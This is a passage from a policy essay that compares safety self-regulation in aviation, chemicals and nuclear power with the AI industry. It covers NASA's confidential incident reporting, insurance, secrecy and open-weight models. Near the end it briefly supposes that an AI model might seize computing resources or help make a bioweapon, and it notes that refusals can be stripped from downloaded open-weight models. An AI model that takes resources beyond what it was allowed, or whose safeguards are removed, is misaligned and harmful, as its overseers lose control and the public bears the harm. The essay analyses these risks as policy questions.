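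Aircraft noise is a better test of features that protect outsiders, because it bothers people on the ground who have not bought a ticket. Passengers rarely choose an airline for its quiet take-offs, so the market rewarded quiet much less reliably than passenger safety. Newer engines were quieter partly because they burned less fuel, which gave airlines a financial reason to buy them, but many older, louder jets stayed in service. Congress had to pass the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 to make airlines retire or modify the loudest large jets by the end of the decade.

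### Reporting mistakes to someone who cannot punish them

Aviation also found a way to learn from mistakes that had not yet killed anyone. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

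The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then add the reports to a public database and send warnings about urgent hazards.

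People who report also gain limited protection from penalties. If the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, it normally does not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it within ten days, did not do it deliberately and have not committed another violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

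In the earlier example, a company had less reason to hide an incident when reporting it did the company less harm and being found out did it more. The aviation system changes both, because it protects only employees who report. It has collected more than a million reports. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because accidents were already becoming rarer before it began. People also choose what to report, so the number of reports does not measure how often something goes wrong.

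An AI reporting system like aviation's would need a recipient that could not prosecute anyone. In California, incident reports go to an emergency office, but the state's attorney general has used OpenAI's disclosures in a lawsuit. The aviation system also protects individuals but not airlines. The same protection could cover an engineer who disclosed a mistake while leaving the AI company liable for the harm. If reporting also protected the company, the company would have less reason to prevent incidents.

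### Which of these conditions does the AI industry meet?

The table compares the three industries with AI in 2026.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | High for explosions, low for pollution | High for accidents | High for crashes | High for some intrusions, low for fraud |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Partial |
| Control of entry | Firms could stay outside the association | Every plant needs a licence | Aircraft, airlines and pilots need certificates | Little, and almost none over altered open-weight models |
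| Sanctions | Mostly peer pressure | Higher premiums, peer pressure and closure | Fines and loss of certificates | Few, and mostly untested |
| Liability | Lawsuits, though pollution is hard to trace | Limited by law, while owners insure their own plants | Airlines pay passengers and families | Unsettled |

AI companies partly share a reputation, since the attack on Hugging Face led officials to examine Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But customers can also tell the companies apart, and some left ChatGPT for Claude. If one developer's scandal sends customers to its rivals, those rivals have less reason to help it improve. Nuclear companies had more reason to help one another, because they had more to lose and less to gain from one another's accidents.

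This could change after a worse accident. Jennifer Nash found that US trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public saw as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. The public may be starting to see AI the same way. The history of Responsible Care suggests that public distrust can produce a code quickly, but that the code may do little for outsiders unless someone can punish companies that ignore it.

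Developers would find it hard to punish one another themselves. Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, and Scientific American's *Safety First* reports that oil companies might have needed an exemption to create their own version of INPO. A trade association may also have priorities other than safety. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. According to one industry representative, the institute's standards came to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet.

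Insurers could help, as they did in nuclear power, if AI companies needed insurance to operate and careless companies paid higher premiums. But an insurer would charge more only for harm it might have to pay for, so insurance would protect outsiders only if developers were liable for harm to them. If courts did not hold a developer liable when its model helped someone commit fraud, the insurer would have no reason to care whether the model refused such requests.

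Secrecy is another obstacle. INPO executive Jeff Place said the institute was drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that companies with new reactor designs would talk to it (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). It had had little contact with some of these companies, many of them developing very small reactors. Established nuclear companies shared their operating experience for decades, but they were not racing to sell rival designs. AI developers are racing to sell rival models, and a detailed account of how a model failed may reveal how they trained it.

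### Breadth, opacity and copying

Boudry and Friederich think AI's many uses may make it harder to regulate. Those uses also make it harder to inspect. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and work out what would cause each one, but an AI model might help someone make a bioweapon, seize computing resources or do harm in a way nobody has thought of. An INPO inspector compares plants that all do the same job, but someone inspecting a general-purpose model would have to consider programming, medical advice and thousands of other uses, and a good grade in one would be weak evidence about the others.

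Accidents involving AI models are harder to learn from because the models are opaque. After a plane crash, investigators can often identify a broken part or a mistaken procedure, and regulators can require every airline to fix it. When a model misbehaves, its developer may see what it did without knowing why. Other developers then learn that the failure is possible but not how to prevent it. Reports would still be useful as warnings, though each might prevent fewer accidents than a report that identifies a faulty part.

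The most serious difference may be that AI models can be copied. INPO can cover every commercial reactor in the United States because each one needs a site, fuel and a licence, and its owner needs insurance. Group selection can preserve a costly feature only if the group also keeps out less careful variants, which the nuclear industry came close to doing. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals without joining an industry body, buying insurance or meeting an inspector. Even if every large developer belonged to such a body, the body could influence an open-weight model only until its release, so its most important decision would be whether to let a member publish the weights at all.
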